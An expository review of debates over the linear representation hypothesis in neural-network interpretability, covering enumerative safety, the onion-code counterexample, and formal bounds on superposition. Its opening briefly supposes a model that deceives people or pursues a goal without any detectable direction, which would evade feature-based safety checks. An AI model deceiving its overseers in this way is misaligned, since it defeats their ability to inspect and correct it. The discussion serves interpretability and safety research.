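"Enumerative safety" is the plan to list all of a model's features and check that none of them is dangerous. Elhage and colleagues raised the idea in 2022. Smith argued that it depends on the strong feature hypothesis, because the guarantee fails if a dangerous disposition is tacit or if nobody can interpret the relevant direction. He compared tacit dispositions to those of bacteria, which behave in ways that promote their reproduction without representing reproduction as a goal. A model might likewise pursue a goal or deceive people without a direction for the goal or for deception.

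Even the strong version, as Smith worded it, isn't quite enough for a safety guarantee. "The vast majority" of features could mean 99%, and a dangerous feature could be in the remaining 1%. For a guarantee, all features would have to be represented linearly, and we would need a way of knowing that the list of features is complete.

Smith didn't think this made the search for features pointless. A researcher looking for examples of worrying behaviour can use whatever directions exist, even if the model stores other things differently. The weak version supports that kind of work, although it doesn't guarantee that any particular danger has a direction. Smith was criticising plans to understand all the features first and expect safety to be easy afterwards.

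### Could an experiment decide?

One reader commented that there may be no empirical difference between the strong version being false and its being true with features people can't interpret. In both cases, researchers would find a mixture of clear and confusing directions, and they couldn't determine why with existing techniques. Smith agreed that the claims were separate and that the linear hypothesis was difficult to test in isolation, but thought researchers should try to find a version that made strong predictions.

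The same reader had tested steering on a large number of concepts and found that it did not work well for many of them, which the reader took as weak evidence against the strong version. The evidence is weak because steering can fail for other reasons. For example, the researchers may have estimated the direction badly, or the model may not use that concept at all, in which case the strong version doesn't require a direction for it.

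When another reader asked whether any experiment could separate the two possibilities, even in principle, Smith said yes, but researchers would need to find a structure that clearly serves some function in the computation and can't usefully be described in terms of directions. Uninterpretable directions would not count, since one can show what a direction does to the computation without naming it. He cited the weekday circles as evidence against independent one-dimensional features. He also warned that people could rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely.

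A reader then suggested that the nonlinear layers in every language model were already such a structure. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation. The 2022 paper had offered another, in which these layers approximately manipulate directions and everything else behaves like noise. Researchers can test this by replacing activation vectors with an autoencoder's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model performs. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that this kind of method still has significant error, which shows no sign of going away. But the error could come from nonlinear representations or from poor autoencoders, so it doesn't settle the question either.

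One reader gave an argument in favour of directions. If a network makes a yes-or-no decision by drawing a flat boundary through activation space, the direction at right angles to the boundary is the one that matters. If the network can also combine features freely, it has reason to keep them in separate subspaces. This supports directions where a network does both in the same layer, but features that it combines without making such decisions could occupy several dimensions. Smith thought that the many robust examples researchers had found were the best reason to believe in linear representations, and that the rest was an empirical question.

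### Smith's later view and the laboratories' change of course

Some readers were not convinced that even the weak version was well supported. Smith later explained that he meant one can often find uncontroversial examples of a network representing something with a direction. He conceded that this is closer to ">0 things are represented as linear directions" than to "some or many features". Showing that many features are represented this way would require further argument.

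Smith's review took a firmer position against the strong feature hypothesis than his essay had. He wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong", and that he had hedged partly to avoid writing a post about why sparse autoencoders were doomed. He thought it was easier to defend the more modest view that atoms are the main internal format, which leaves their interpretation open, but he remained sceptical of that too. He also thought the strong feature hypothesis had become much less influential since 2024, probably mostly for reasons other than his essay.

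In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. They had tried to detect harmful requests, including some disguised in ways absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A probe limited to a single autoencoder direction could not fit the training data, and one with about 20 directions fitted it but did worse on the new disguises. They said it was unclear whether a model has a set of "true concepts". The successful probe was itself a direction, so the result is evidence against the autoencoders' catalogue of features but is compatible with the weak version of the hypothesis. The probe may have found a feature that the autoencoder missed, or a useful mixture of many features.

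By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, but it still used autoencoders to discover things nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had moved from its long-term focus on breaking models down into interpretable components to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons were largely practical, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and monitor reasoning that models don't write down, so a laboratory could make the same choice while believing that every feature is a direction.

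## August 2024 to 2026: a counterexample and more exact statements

A single feature that a network uses but does not store as a direction would refute the claim that all features are directions. Later in August 2024, Csordás, Manning and colleagues presented such a feature as a counterexample to Smith's strong version in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*.

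They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single activation vector after each token. Each network read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30, then a start signal, and then had to output the same symbols in the same order. When it began its output, its only record of the sequence was its activation vector. Networks with 48 units repeated 95% of new sequences without error, and those with 128 or more repeated nearly all of them.

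### Storing position by magnitude

Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own subspace, a set of directions reserved for the symbol in that position. They searched for these subspaces and copied the contents of some of them from one sequence's activation vector into another's. If the guess was right, the network would output the second sequence with only the symbols in those positions replaced. They then tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Their third method assumed no separate subspaces and replaced a symbol using the magnitude for its position. The table shows how often each intervention produced the intended sequence.

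| Units in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap subspaces for single symbols | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap subspaces for pairs of symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Change a symbol at its magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Csordás and colleagues tested whether the zeros arose because the search for subspaces doesn't work in small networks. They trained other 64-unit networks that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence. In those networks, swapping the subspaces for pairs succeeded 95% of the time, so the method can find subspaces in a network of this size when they exist.

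The original small networks used a different code. These networks have gates that control how much each new symbol changes the activation vector. In the 64-unit network, the gates closed gradually and all together, so each symbol entered the vector at a smaller scale than the one before. In a simplified version of the code, the first symbol's vector has its full length, the second's is scaled by 0.4, the third's by 0.16, and so on. The later symbols combined have less weight than the first, so the output layer picks out the first symbol. The network receives that symbol as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves the second symbol as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

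Decimal digits work in a similar way. The number 0.372 stores 3, 7 and 2 on a single axis, at scales of a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth. Rounding down to one decimal place gives the 3, and subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.072, which gives the 7. But no linear function of the number gives the middle digit, because that digit rises from 0 to 9 between 0.300 and 0.399 and drops back to 0 at 0.400, and a linear function can't rise and then fall. Over all the numbers from 0.000 to 0.999, the best linear function explains 99% of the variance in the first digit but only about 1% in the middle one.

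On the 64-unit networks, a linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences, and an ordinary nonlinear probe that had to read all the positions at once recovered 4%. A probe designed to read and remove one symbol at a time recovered 97%. In the Othello study, nonlinear probes had succeeded where linear ones failed, so researchers knew the information was there, but standard probes of both kinds would have missed it in these networks.

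The network probably uses this code because it is short of dimensions. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations to tell apart, which is a lot for 64 dimensions. If magnitude marks the position, the network needs only 30 directions.

This breaks Olah's condition that scaling a feature should change only its intensity. In the simplified version, shrinking the first symbol's vector to 0.4 of its length turns it into the same symbol in second position. His addition condition still holds because the activation vector is a sum of contributions, so the third intervention can work by subtracting the old symbol's scaled vector and adding the new one's. The trained networks are more complicated, however. The intervention allowed the scale to shrink at a different rate for each unit, so a symbol's direction may also change somewhat from one position to the next.

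### From a toy task to language models

The result refutes the claim that every feature in every neural network has its own direction. It is weaker evidence against Smith's wording, which referred only to "the vast majority" of features. The magnitude-based intervention also worked on the networks with 512 or more units, which did reserve a subspace for each position, so its success doesn't show that a network lacks linear representations. The evidence that the smallest networks lack them is that the other two interventions failed there.

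Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could appear in transformers, the networks behind current language models, but they did not test this. They argue that language models also have to fit a huge number of features into relatively small activation vectors. But the onion code only works if the network reads the symbols back in a fixed order, and they acknowledge that it can't serve as a general memory. It is also less useful in transformers, because they keep activation vectors for every token in the text and can access any of them.

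Some later work overstates the result. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes it as coming partly from "reduced-scale LLMs", although the experiments used only recurrent networks on the repeat task. The paper also calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but its version of that claim is easier to refute than Smith's because it also requires the directions to be universal, scalable and disentangled.

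### A claim that no counterexample can refute

The weak version has the opposite problem. It claims only that some features are directions, so finding a nonlinear feature doesn't refute it. One clear example is enough to establish it, which leaves nothing further to test. Lee and colleagues argue that most papers that invoke the hypothesis rely on this version, and they question whether it deserves to be called a hypothesis.

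One example of a linear feature doesn't justify expecting the next feature to be linear. Lee and colleagues point out that even features with the same name can differ. One study of "gender" tested whether a direction leads from "king" to "queen", while another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. Lee and colleagues also cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that in two language models a linear map could take the representation of a country to that of its capital, but not the representation of a company to that of its chief executive. Such a map tended to exist when the two names often occurred together in the training data.

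The main mathematical arguments that training produces linear representations apply only to a model's last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has fully explained this mismatch, so a proof about the last layer can't justify using linear methods in other layers.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose that each claim concern one feature and specify five things in advance: the model, the layer, the feature, the data, and how much error to tolerate. They then separate two questions:

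- Formation: is there a linear function (plus a constant) that recovers the feature from the activation vectors, with an average error on the data no larger than the tolerance?
- Use: if researchers change the feature in the activation vector, does the model's output change as it should?

With a tolerance of 5%, the Othello results no longer conflict, because they concern two different features. In the network's middle layers, "mine or yours" passes the first test and "black or white" fails it. The steering experiment answers the second question for "mine or yours". At the same tolerance, the symbols in the repeat task are linearly decodable in the 1,024-unit networks, where a linear probe recovered 99% of sequences, but not in the 64-unit ones.

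The definition makes a claim testable, but some tests are still uninformative. Researchers can pick a convenient feature or a loose tolerance, although they would have to do so openly. The data also have to be varied enough, because a linear function can generally fit any labels if there are no more inputs than dimensions. For example, a probe could appear to find almost any property in 49 weekday questions if the activation vectors had thousands of entries. Since the definition uses an average, a feature can also pass even if the probe fails badly on rare inputs.

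### Separating a feature and reading its value

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues had already proposed a stricter condition in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, which appeared in the same month as the onion result. They use "weak" to describe how well a linear function can read a single feature, whereas Smith uses it to describe how many features are linear.

They consider features that are either present (1) or absent (0). A feature is weakly linearly represented if some linear function gives a higher reading on every input where the feature is present than on any input where it is absent. This is linear separability, and the gap between the two groups can be arbitrarily small. Their stricter condition requires the reading to be within a small error ε of 1 whenever the feature is present and within ε of 0 whenever it is absent.

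The difference matters when the network has to combine features. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a neuron should detect whether two features are both present. It can add the two readings, subtract 1, and apply a ReLU. If both features are present, the output is at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. If only one is present, the output is at most 1.1 + 0.1 − 1 = 0.2, and if neither is, it is 0, so the next layer can easily tell whether both are present.

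For features that are merely separable, Hänni and colleagues consider a square whose points have coordinates between −1 and 1. One feature is present when the first coordinate is positive, and the other when the second is. Points with both features can be arbitrarily close to points with only one, and a layer can't turn an arbitrarily small difference between inputs into a large difference between outputs. They conclude that no single layer can make "both features are present" linearly separable.

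That conclusion is slightly too strong for this example. Three ReLU neurons can compute the smaller of the two coordinates, which is positive exactly when both features are present. But this value is 0.001 at (0.3, 0.001) and −0.001 at (0.3, −0.001), so a tiny amount of interference would reverse the answer. The argument does show that no layer can, on every input, output a value close to 1 when both features are present and close to 0 otherwise. Outputs separated this way are more useful than a correct sign in a network with superposition, where some interference is normal.

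Their mathematics also shows why Lee and colleagues are right to distinguish forming a feature from using it. If only a few input features are active at a time, a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights makes every pairwise combination of them linearly readable with small error. A probe might therefore find a direction for "the text is in French and asks a question" even if the model never uses that combination.

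### How many features can a linear function read?

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) studied how much superposition a linear code allows. They asked how many dimensions a layer needs for m features if at most k of them are active on any one input. They treat a feature as any function that assigns a number to a text, whether or not a model represents it.

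They split the hypothesis into two parts. Linear representation is the 2022 formula for writing features into the activation vector. Linear accessibility requires that each feature can be read with a probe vector, whose dot product with the activation vector gives the feature's value to within ε on every input with at most k active features. Linear representation doesn't guarantee linear accessibility, although Elhage and colleagues had presented accessibility as one of its benefits.

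If the decoder may be nonlinear, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse data from a few measurements. The decoder outputs the list of feature values whose absolute values have the smallest sum, among all lists that could have produced the activation vector.

A linear decoder can't search like this, so the code itself has to keep interference low. Interference from k active features can add up, so each overlap must be below about ε/k to keep the total below ε. Random vectors can keep their overlaps below μ if the number of dimensions is of order (log m)/μ². Substituting ε/k for μ gives k² (log m)/ε², so for a fixed ε the number of dimensions grows as k² log m. Garg and colleagues prove that every arrangement needs at least the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, so none can do much better than random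 vectors.

The table evaluates the three formulas with natural logarithms, leaving out constant factors and the dependence on ε.

| | 1,000,000 features, 10 active | 2,000,000 features, 10 active | 1,000,000 features, 20 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough with nonlinear decoding | 115 | 122 | 216 |
| Minimum with linear decoding | 500 | 530 | 1,400 |
| Enough with linear decoding | 1,400 | 1,450 | 5,500 |

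Adding features requires few extra dimensions, which supports the idea that a layer can hold far more features than it has dimensions. Under linear decoding, however, the number of dimensions needed rises steeply with the number of active features. Doubling the number of active features quadruples the last figure but doesn't quite double the first.

These figures leave out constant factors, so they aren't counts of neurons. With the constants included, the random construction in the proof needs about 22,000 dimensions for a million features with ten active, even if readings may be off by as much as 0.5. That is more than five times the length of Llama 3.1 8B's activation vectors. But the proof covers the worst case, in which all the interference pushes a reading in the same direction. On typical inputs some of the interference would cancel, so fewer dimensions could be enough for a model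 if occasional errors are acceptable.

Garg and colleagues show that the same lower bound applies when features are either present or absent and a linear function only has to separate the two cases. Requiring only separability therefore can't save a network many dimensions. Adding a constant and a ReLU to each probe doesn't change this. They leave open what a two-layer decoder could do.

Given this split, the onion code is a counterexample to linear accessibility and to the idea that each feature has its own direction, but not to the 2022 formula for writing features. If we treat "this symbol is in this position" as a feature that is either present or absent, the activation vector in the simplified code is a sum of fixed vectors, so the code satisfies linear representation as Garg and colleagues define it. But the vectors for one symbol in different positions are parallel. A probe that gives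 1 for the symbol in first place gives 0.4 for second place and 0.16 for third, so no threshold can separate second place from both first and third.

Linear accessibility doesn't require the features' directions to be nearly at right angles to each other, either. Suppose a model represents "cat" by the vector (1, 0) and "happy" by (0.6, 0.8), which are about 53 degrees apart. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1.25) does the reverse. Instead, each probe must be nearly at right angles to the other features' representation vectors. A feature can have one direction for writing and another for reading, although the two must nearly coincide if both sets of vectors have lengths close to 1 and the error is small.

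*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. These claims differ in what kind of mathematical object a feature is and in which changes of coordinates leave a representation the same. For example, doubling the scale of one axis doubles a steering vector's entry on that axis but halves a probe's entry. A researcher who uses a probe as a steering vector is therefore making an extra assumption about the geometry of the space.
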